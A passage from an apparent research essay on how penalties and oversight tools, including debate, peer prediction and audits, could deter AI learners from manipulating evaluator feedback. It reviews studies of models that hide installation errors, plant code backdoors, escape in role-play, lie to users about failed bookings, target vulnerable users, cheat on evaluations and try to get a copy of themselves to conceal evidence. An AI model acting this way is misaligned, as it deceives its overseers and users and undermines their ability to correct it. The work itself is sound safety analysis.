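An evaluator can also penalise silence, suspecting that it conceals a failure. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF in which the learner sees everything that happens but the evaluator sees only part of it. In their main example, a learner installs software on a user's computer, and the evaluator judges it by the log. One program, CUDA, lets other software run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The learner can skip CUDA, try to install it with errors visible, or try to install it and discard any error messages. If the log doesn't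 mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the learner skipped it or hid a failure.

Some invented numbers show how the evaluator's suspicion affects the learner. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1, skipping it 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. The installation succeeds 10% of the time, and when it does, the log is the same whether or not the learner hides errors. The evaluator sees a log with no errors and estimates the chance that a failure was hidden.

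| Learner's choice | True average value | Average score if the evaluator suspects 20% | Average score if the evaluator suspects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Install, errors visible | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Install, errors hidden | −1.7 | −0.26 | −0.98 |

The best choice is to skip CUDA, but neither evaluator rewards it most. The trusting evaluator gives the highest score for hiding errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. The learner gets a higher score than it would under the best policy, and the evaluator overestimates its work more on average. The suspicious evaluator deters hiding, but it pushes the learner to attempt an installation that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. The learner does worse work in order to make the evaluator underestimate it less. They compare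 it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting with her supervisor proving how much work she did last week, leaving no time to plan next week's.

Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification cover a wide class of cases. Suppose each state of the world always produces the same observation, and no policy both is best and looks best to the evaluator. Then a learner with the best-looking policy must engage in at least one of the two.

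The developer may be able to do better by allowing for what the evaluator couldn't see. Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. In one, the evaluator was 90% confident that silence meant a successful installation, so the learner skipped the installation and got credit for it. When they included the evaluator's beliefs in the learning process, the learner found the best policy in three of the tests. They attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't fully determined which policy was best.

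In the remaining test, the learner still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the learner would have hidden a failure, so the developer can learn from the feedback only the average value the evaluator places on the two cases. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, values of 5 and 5 produce the same feedback as values of 105 and −95. The developer can't find out which pair is right by collecting more comparisons of the same logs. A learner trained on the second pair might have a strong reason to hide errors even though the developer has modelled the evaluator's beliefs perfectly.

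Lang and colleagues show that when the feedback leaves no such ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But developers would have to learn those beliefs, which differ between people, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. The tests also used a simulated person and only a few possible actions. They support the idea of correcting for missing information, but they don't show that a developer could do it for a learner with thousands of lines of logs and many ways to change them.

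### Hiding information to help

An evaluator might try the simpler rule of penalising every action that removes information. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) show in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that this could discourage useful behaviour. They study an assistant that has exactly the same goal as the person it helps, but only the person knows that goal at the start. The assistant interferes with observations if it takes an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same practical effects.

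In one example, a person wants to install CUDA and asks for a list of available versions. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but has no way to tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list and she chooses from the rest. A self-interested assistant could use the same method to steer her towards a version that makes its work look better. An auditor who sees only the shortened list can't tell which assistant produced it. To find out, the auditor has to check whether the missing versions were incompatible.

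Less detailed information can also help someone who makes mistakes. In another example, a person chooses between two settings, the better of which is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, while the other is worth nothing. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options seem closer in value. With the manual, the person chooses correctly about 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses correctly about 98% of the time. Her average payoff is 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so the assistant does slightly better by withholding the details.

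Emmons and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a person chooses among five products and the assistant can hide some of them. When the assistant had no private information, hiding products only made the results worse. As its private information increased, it did better by hiding more products. If the person chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five, in effect making the choice itself.

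Hiding information is often unnecessary. The assistant and the person can always do as well without it if the assistant has no private information and the person responds optimally, or if the assistant can freely explain what it knows. In one example, an assistant acting in the person's interests turns logging back on so she can see whether an installation failed. An evaluator could therefore require explanations instead of letting the assistant filter information, although Emmons and colleagues point out that explanations take time and people may not understand them. Emmons and colleagues also assume that the assistant shares the person's goals, and a learner that manipulates feedback might give misleading explanations too.

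### What training leaves behind

Penalising only detected manipulation does not discourage methods that leave no trace. Suppose 90% of a learner's outputs are honest at first, 9% are manipulated by a method that audits detect nine times in ten, and 1% are manipulated by a method that audits never detect. Honest work earns a reward of 1, and manipulation by either method adds 0.5. The evaluator audits every output and subtracts 2 when it detects manipulation. The detectable method therefore earns −0.3 on average, and the untraceable method earns 1.5. At each step, training multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by $e^{0.1R}$, where $R$ is its average reward, then rescales the frequencies to add up to 100%.

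| Training step | Honest outputs | Detectable method | Untraceable method | Outputs caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 8.1% |
| 25 | 95.9% | 0.4% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 88.1% | 0.01% | 11.9% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 37.8% | almost 0% | 62.2% | almost 0% |

For the first 25 steps, the learner becomes more honest and the evaluator sees manipulation fall sharply. After that, honesty declines while the audit results keep improving. The learner doesn't need to plan this or know that audits exist.

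The audits still reduce manipulation. Without them, both methods would earn 1.5 and manipulation would reach 94% of outputs by step 100 instead of 62%. But most of that manipulation would use the detectable method, so an evaluator that checked for it would at least discover the problem. A possible compromise is to keep some kinds of audit out of training and use them only to measure how much manipulation remains. These audits would have to look for different traces, because a second copy of the same audit would miss the same method.

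In the 2026 experiment by Hahm and colleagues, training likewise spread a habit that the evaluator disliked, the use of the word "AI". But they had planted that habit deliberately and it was easy to see, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces manipulation that leaves no trace.

### Traces that appear later

Manipulation that leaves no trace today may leave one next year. A user who tries to run CUDA will discover that the installation failed, and a hidden fault in a program may eventually cause a crash. The evaluator can treat these later events as additional signals. If $D$ is the probability that manipulation eventually leads to a penalty, $\Phi$ is the corresponding probability for honest work, and the learner values a delayed penalty at a fraction $\delta$ of an immediate one, deterrence requires

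$$\delta\,(D-\Phi)\,S \ge g.$$

Suppose a fault leads to a penalty within a year 20% of the time, honest work looks faulty 5% of the time, and the learner weighs a penalty next year half as much as one now. If manipulation gains the learner 0.5, a spread of about 6.7 is enough to deter it. The prospect of later evidence can therefore deter the learner even if immediate audits can't distinguish manipulation from honest work.

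The prospect of later detection deters a learner with foresight only if the developer's promise to re-examine old outputs is credible. To influence a learner without foresight, the developer must connect the later evidence to the original output and use it in further training. By then, the developer may have replaced the model, but can still use the examples to train the next one.

Waiting can also make evidence harder to interpret. If CUDA stops working after a year, the cause may be the learner's installation or something the user has changed since. As alternative explanations accumulate, $\Phi$ rises and the deterrent weakens. A learner that can predict which faults will be discovered can also choose ones that won't be. And some manipulation may never produce later evidence, such as persuading an evaluator to overrate a painting, which can't malfunction later the way software can.

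## How quickly does oversight weaken as the capability gap grows?

The examples so far took the detection rate as given. In practice it probably falls as the learner becomes more capable than the evaluator, and the faster it falls, the more the penalty has to grow. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how fast it falls by having language models play four games between an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary that tries to defeat the oversight, called Houdini. The Guard corresponds to the evaluator and Houdini to the learner.

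### Ratings for Guards and Houdinis

Engels and colleagues use Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn a difference in skill into a chance of winning. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal players each win half the time. A Guard wins 24% of its games when it is 200 points behind, 9% when it is 400 behind, and 1% when it is 800 behind.

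Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one for playing the Guard and one for playing Houdini. They compared these with the model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The 14 models' Chatbot Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 for a small version of Llama 3.2 to 1,377 for the early 2025 version of GPT-4o.

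They expected skill at any one game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level $g_1$, a model can't really play, and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level $g_2$, it already plays as well as the game allows. In between, skill rises in a straight line:

$$E(g)=\begin{cases}E_1 & g\le g_1\\ E_1+m\,(g-g_1) & g_1<g<g_2\\ E_2 & g\ge g_2.\end{cases}$$

The slope $m$ is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

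A counting game shows all three stages. Two players take turns removing between one and four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The player who goes first can always win by taking one token, then answering each of the opponent's moves with one that brings the total for the two moves to five. Once a model has found this strategy, more capability doesn't improve its play. Engels and colleagues asked models to write programs that play the game, and the programs' ratings roughly followed the expected shape, with some exceptions among the weaker models.

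### Four games with different slopes

In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out through discussion which of the six players is secretly eliminating them. Ratings rose with general ability in both roles, but faster in the villager role, so extra ability helped detection more than deception.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third, the Guard, picks a winner without seeing the source text. On three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. Engels and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests a good judge might cope with very persuasive debaters. But they used only 20 questions from each set, and on the fourth set more capable models were not much better in either role.

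Wargames is a role-play in which one model, the Houdini, tries to escape from a fictional AI company and another, the Guard, tries to prevent it. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped. More capable models were rated higher as Guards, but capability hardly affected ratings as Houdinis. It's hard to know how much of this result reflects oversight and how much reflects the kinds of story the narrator tends to produce. A scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chat site, appeared in 12% of the transcripts.

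Of the four games, Backdoor Code is the closest to auditing a learner's work. Houdini alters a correct program so that it still passes its tests but fails on one input of Houdini's choosing, and the Guard has to say whether the program contains something hidden. The game favoured the Guards at the abilities tested, since even the strongest Houdinis won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdinis' performance rose steeply with general ability, while the Guards' barely changed. If those trends continued, the Guards' advantage would shrink as both sides became more capable.

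The line is steep because stronger models more often managed to produce an altered program that worked at all. This makes it less alarming, since stronger models' working alterations were no more likely to get past the Guards. In terms of the deterrence condition, greater ability raised the learner's expected gain from an attempt but left the detection rate about the same.

### Overseeing in a chain

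A Guard that is too weak to oversee a much stronger model directly might oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. For example, a gap of 400 points could be split into four steps of 100. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each one easier but also creates more points where oversight can fail.

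Whether a chain helps depends on how the two roles compare when the players have equal general ability. Suppose both slopes are 1 and the Guard has a head start of $A$ points over a Houdini of the same general ability. If the chain covers a general gap $\Delta$ in $n$ equal steps, the Guard at each step is behind by $\Delta/n - A$, and the chain succeeds with probability

$$\left(1+10^{(\Delta/n-A)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

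For a general gap of 1,000 points, this gives:

| Guard's head start | Success in one step | Success with the best chain | Steps in that chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1 |
| 400 | 3% | 25% | 5 |
| 800 | 24% | 86% | 6 |

A chain can therefore turn a likely failure into a likely success, but only if the game favours the overseer when both players have equal ability. If the game is even at equal ability, splitting the capability gap doesn't help.

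Engels and colleagues applied the same calculation to their four games, using the fitted lines and the best number of steps. At a general gap of 400 points, the chain succeeds 13.5% of the time in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further as the gap grows.

These figures are extrapolations, because the best and worst of the 14 models were only 274 points apart and no pair had a gap of 400. Engels and colleagues also played only single steps and multiplied the results, but in a real chain, a mistake at one step could make the next step more or less likely to fail. They told the Houdinis to misbehave instead of training them to. They acknowledge that Chatbot Arena measures general ability imperfectly and that their games are much simpler than real oversight. Every model they used is far behind the systems of late 2026.

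Engels and colleagues are concerned with cases where one oversight failure means an AI has permanently escaped, so they calculate how the chance of keeping control falls with each round. A chain that fails nine times in ten is useless in such cases, and even with a 10% failure rate, the chance of keeping control drops below half after seven rounds. Deterrence can tolerate much higher failure rates because the learner compares averages over many outputs. If we treat the success rates as detection rates, and assume that every output is audited, there are no false alarms and the gain from manipulation is 0.5, then penalty spreads of 3.7 in Mafia, 5 in Backdoor Code and 5.3 in Wargames would be enough to deter manipulation.

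Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin. If the judge is equally accurate whichever side is true, it rejects false claims 51.7% of the time and true ones 48.3% of the time. With a gap of only 3.4 percentage points, deterrence would need a spread of nearly 15, and an honest learner would lose about 7 per output on average. The same reading as before gives a spread of only about 1, which is misleading because it ignores false alarms. On the equal-accuracy assumption, Debate has the highest success rate of the four but the weakest deterrent. False alarms could also undermine the Backdoor Code figure, because every program in that game comes from a Houdini and a Guard that flagged everything would never lose.

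### From capability gap to penalty

The Elo formula also gives a rough idea of how penalties would have to grow. The following is illustrative arithmetic and not a result from Engels and colleagues. Let $\Delta_{\text{task}}$ be the task-specific gap, meaning the learner's rating at manipulating minus the evaluator's rating at catching it. Suppose that the Guard's chance of winning is also the detection rate, that the evaluator audits every output without false alarms, and that manipulation gains the learner 0.5. The condition $a\,d\,S \ge g$ then becomes

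$$S \ge 0.5\left(1+10^{\Delta_{\text{task}}/400}\right).$$

With the spread of 2 from the original inspection game, the detection rate falls below the required 25% once the learner is about 191 points ahead.

| Penalty spread | Detection rate needed | Largest task-specific gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 191 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 636 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 1,040 |
| 2,000 | 0.025% | 1,441 |

The first tenfold increase in the spread moves the limit by 445 points, and each further tenfold increase moves it by about 400. The penalty therefore has to grow exponentially with the gap.

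The slopes determine how quickly a learner reaches these limits. Suppose the learner gains 400 points of general ability while the evaluator stays the same. If the learner's slope is 1, the task-specific gap grows by 400 and, if that gap is already large, the penalty has to grow about tenfold. With a slope of 2, the penalty has to grow about a hundredfold. If the learner's line is flat, as it is for the Houdinis in Debate and Wargames, the penalty doesn't have to grow. If the evaluator also gains 400 points, only the difference between the two slopes matters, and an evaluator with the steeper line would narrow the gap.

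False alarms limit how large the capability gap can be before deterrence fails. If audits wrongly flag 1% of honest work, deterrence needs a detection rate above 1%. Under the Elo formula, the detection rate falls to 1% at a gap of about 800 points, and beyond that no penalty is large enough to deter manipulation. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the limit is about 510 points.

The exponential growth comes from the shape of the Elo curve, which nobody has checked against real oversight at gaps of 1,000 points. The detection rate could level off. If a simple safeguard caught 5% of manipulation however capable the learner was, a spread of 10 would always be enough in the example without false alarms. The rate could also drop to zero at some finite gap, for instance if the learner found a method that leaves no trace. The Backdoor Code results also suggest that a Houdini's wins partly reflect its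 competence, so treating the Guard's win rate as a detection rate may exaggerate how fast detection declines.

### Early studies of learners and their evaluators

A direct test of deterrence would train learners of increasing ability against the same evaluator, under several penalties, and measure how much they manipulate using information that the evaluator doesn't have. None of the studies below does all of this, but some do part of it.

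Unlike the models in Engels and colleagues' games, a model in training learns from playing, so it could get better at passing the evaluator's checks without becoming more capable in general. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after the training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

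Wen and colleagues found that training made people approve the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly made the outputs more accurate. It also made mistakes harder to catch. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model built from judgements on the same kind of task and the other with a reward model built from general votes on Chatbot Arena.

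| Training | Wrong outputs caught before | Wrong outputs caught after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Under the Elo formula, these drops correspond to the learner gaining about 170 points in each of the question-answering cases and 136 in programming. If those gains were typical, a single round of training could use up most of the 191 points that a spread of 2 allows.

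The evidence has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to major bugs. The training code cut the passages so short that most examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model could still learn to sound right without that information, so the setup pushed it towards persuasion. They re-ran the question-answering experiment with the general reward, and the misleading behaviour disappeared with just a newer base model and some small fixes. Once they also fixed the main bugs, training greatly improved the model's accuracy. They did not re-run the programming experiment, although they found that about 35% of its prompts had also been cut short.

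Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but their correction suggests that the incentive matters most when a learner can't improve its ratings honestly. A learner that can earn high ratings through good work has less to gain from manipulation. This gives some reason to hope that more capable learners will have less incentive to manipulate feedback on tasks they can do well. It is less reassuring for tasks where even excellent work wouldn't satisfy the evaluator.

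In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot often couldn't earn the best feedback by being honest. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot tries to book a ticket and gets an error that the user can't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a setting that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage the harmful wishes of users who would reward it for doing so.

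The chatbot also learned whom to manipulate. When only 2% of the simulated therapy users were open to manipulation, it gave them harmful advice and treated everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no change from the original model. An evaluator that examined 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing every vulnerable user. It could audit more conversations with vulnerable users, but it would first have to know that the chatbot's behavior depended on vulnerability.

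Williams and colleagues then tried something close to deterrence. They used GPT-4o-mini, which they expected to judge better than the small models in the experiment, to review the training conversations. In most versions they discarded the conversations it judged harmful, and in one they penalised the chatbot by training it against them. Reviewing often reduced the harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, training led the chatbot to stop lying about bookings and start talking users out of making them, which the reviewer was less likely to notice even though it was not weaker than the chatbot.

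Williams and colleagues used simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so their results are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. They also didn't vary the size of the penalty or the ability of the learner, so the experiment can't show whether a heavier penalty would have worked.

### People against current models

The best recent evidence on human evaluators concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people chatted with either an AI or a human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had helped choose the topics, had done about eight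 hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters eight more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations, but the AI still did better by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment on donations to charity, people who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than people who chatted about something else. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence.

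The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. An evaluator reading a learner's explanations could apply the same limit. This would remove one source of the gap without making the evaluator smarter, but it wouldn't make the explanations true, and the restricted AI was still as persuasive as the experts.

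Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Most of the persuasion wore off. Among participants whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again, usually about ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect training on feedback, because evaluators normally rate an output right after reading it.

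The experiments measure how far people change their minds, not how often they catch manipulation. The participants weren't looking for errors and earned nothing for finding them, and many of the policy questions had no correct answer. The AI was instructed to persuade and faced no penalty for inaccurate claims. A trained evaluator with time to check facts would presumably do better. The results are mainly evidence against relying on an evaluator's unaided impression of whether a learner is being honest.

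### Cheating that evaluators do catch

METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

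| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and the range for the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Still, an evaluator that missed the cheating would have given the model a score more than twenty times as high as one that caught it and counted it as failure. A learner rewarded with such scores would have much to gain from avoiding detection.

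The cheating rate covers only what METR detected, so it can't be turned into a detection rate without knowing how much METR missed. METR adds that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. It also didn't test whether a penalty would have reduced the cheating. METR takes some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

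For the same reason, METR would be more worried if a future model appeared to behave much better, because it might have learned to evade detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Apollo Research, which also tested the model, found that it mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had become harder to monitor.

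When detected cheating falls, an evaluator therefore needs another way to tell whether the model has been deterred from cheating or is concealing it. METR says outside testers can't settle this with an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

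## Can oversight tools restore the evaluator's ability to detect manipulation?

An evaluator that can't recognise a learner's manipulation could ask another AI system to look for it. But a system capable enough to help may also be able to mislead the evaluator, so the evaluator needs a way to reward the helper without checking all its work. Researchers have developed two main ways to do this. In debate, the helper earns reward by exposing flaws in the learner's work. In peer prediction, each system earns reward if its answer helps a weak model predict what other systems answered. Both methods are meant to widen the gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which determines how large the penalty has to be.

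### Breaking a claim into pieces

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue before a weaker judge in a zero-sum game. Suppose a learner adds up 1,024 invoices and reports a total that is too high. An opponent disputes it, so the learner has to give a total for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two add up to the reported total. If they do, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opponent says which. They split that half the same way and continue until one invoice is left, which the judge reads.

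The judge has done ten additions and read one invoice. The opponent has done far more work, because it must add up invoices as well as the learner can to pick the half with the wrong total. The debaters therefore need to be evenly matched, but the judge can be much weaker than both. If the reported total was right, an honest learner can give the correct figure for every part and win whichever one the opponent challenges.

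In a debate where both sides play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks one written proof is limited to the class NP, which most theorists believe is smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) finds that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of the transcript to reach the right verdict.

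### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2018 protocol was designed for debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited power and don't play perfectly, so a dishonest debater can sometimes use little computation to produce an argument that an equally capable opponent can't refute with any reasonable amount. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020.

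The string that the learner secretly made with SHA-256 is an extreme case. The learner claims that none of the $2^{100}$ short inputs beginning with 111 produces the string. Asked to break this claim down, it divides the inputs into two halves and says of each half that it contains no match. One of these statements is false, but the opponent has no practical way to find out which because, although it is as capable as the learner, it doesn't know what the learner did. If it guesses at each of the 100 steps, it has a 1 in $2^{100}$ chance of ending at the right input, no better than if the evaluator had tested one random input without a debate.

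In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate for debaters with limited computing power. The learner sets out its computation step by step, and an opponent with similar resources repeats it and points to any step that went wrong. An honest debater can win with polynomial computation, even against a dishonest one that uses exponentially more. But this method solves a narrower class of problems, and it doesn't help with the SHA-256 string, because even an honest learner couldn't carry out the $2^{100}$ steps needed to prove its claim.

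The same three researchers covered a broader class in 2025 with prover–estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into parts, and the estimator gives a probability that each part is true, rather than having to name a false one. The prover then picks a part where the estimate looks wrong, and the debate continues there. If the prover hides a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, it can't identify which estimates to challenge, so it gains little from hiding the flaw.

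This protocol works only if the claim has a stable breakdown, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change the overall answer. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover by a certain factor, according to AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*. If a superhuman learner is the prover, the evaluator needs access to a system more powerful than the learner.

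### Claims that survive small errors

Li and colleagues handle the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the learner says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the learner is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of picking one the learner is wrong about, even if the critic doesn't know which papers those are.

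Now suppose the learner says that only 50 papers support the claim. A single false one would overturn the majority, so the critic's chance of picking a false one falls to 1 in 50. Under Li and colleagues' protocol, the critic can object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if the critic is right, the learner loses. This forces the learner to use robust arguments. Li and colleagues measure sensitivity by $\rho$, the fractional block sensitivity, which is about 4 in the 66-paper example and 50 in the 50-paper example. A critic that samples with the right probabilities has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false part.

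Judging a single paper may itself require a debate. If the debate goes down through $\ell$ levels, the critic catches a false claim with probability at least

$$\rho^{-\ell}.$$

With 99 parts at each of three levels, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If $\rho$ is 4, one debate catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64, and about 293 debates catch it with 99% probability. Deterrence takes fewer debates, since one per output is enough to deter a manipulation worth 0.5 if the penalty spread is 32. If the judge is right about the bottom claims, an honest learner can always win, so there are no false alarms.

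In practice the judge will make mistakes. If it gets 10% of the bottom claims wrong, whether they are true or false, the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates is 1.25 percentage points, the spread has to be 40, and an honest learner loses an average of 4 per output. If it gets 1% wrong, the spread is about 33 and the honest learner loses an average of 0.33. A small error rate on bottom claims therefore matters a great deal when each debate has only a small chance of reaching the flaw.

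Li and colleagues' guarantee is attractive for an evaluator that can't predict the learner, because honesty is each debater's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other debater does. The critic follows a fixed sampling rule and doesn't need a list of the learner's tricks. In the older prover–estimator debate, every dishonest strategy has a reply that defeats it, but finding that reply may require understanding the strategy in detail, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions.

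Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers. When the best breakdown of a claim has sensitivity $\rho$ at each of its $\ell$ levels, finding a flaw takes on the order of $\rho^{\ell}$ queries. The SHA-256 claim has a $\rho$ of 2 and 100 levels, which again gives $2^{100}$.

It is unclear how many practical questions have stable breakdowns. AISI expects most real arguments to contain at least one unstable point. For example, if the debaters misinterpret the question at the start, even a large amount of good evidence may support the wrong conclusion. It can also be hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent. If all 66 papers rely on the same faulty dataset and the judge doesn't recognise the fault, the judge will approve whichever paper the critic picks.

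### People judging debates

The best recent evidence on human judges is encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned scientific and technical developments little known to the public, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Reading a debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

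Combining judgements helped. A confidence-weighted vote was right 65.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 45.8% before it. Individual answers were also more likely to be correct when people were more confident. In a larger pool of participants who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up 27.6% of the total.

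The table shows what these figures mean for deterrence, assuming that judges are equally accurate whichever side is right, every output goes to a debate, and manipulation gains the learner 0.5. In the last row, the evaluator penalises the learner only when a highly confident judge rules against it.

| Verdicts the evaluator uses | Accuracy | Penalty spread needed | Honest learner's average loss |
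|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 57.6% | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 65.3% | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| One judge, larger pool | 61.3% | 2.2 | 0.86 |
| Larger pool, only highly confident verdicts | 75.0% | 3.6 | 0.25 |

If the evaluator ignores hesitant judges, it penalizes learners less often, so each penalty must be larger. But an honest learner loses less than a third as much, because a larger share of the penalties falls on learners that manipulate feedback.

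Nobody had trained the debaters to exploit these judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses manipulative rhetoric. They wrote debates about detective stories, then rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to first impressions. In a study with 369 people, this moved verdicts towards the manipulative side by 8.6 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. They didn't update the other side's speeches to answer the manipulative versions, and a real reply might have weakened the effect.

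Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. They also couldn't establish an effect for any single technique. Still, a drop of 8.6 percentage points would take a judge who is right 57.6% of the time to 49%, no better than a coin toss, and no penalty would then deter manipulation. The two figures come from studies that used different tasks, so this is only a rough indication of how close such a judge is to chance.

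Weaker AI judges benefited less reliably from debate than people did. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model was both the learner and its critic, and the weaker model was the judge. The critic helped in three pairs, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking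 them.

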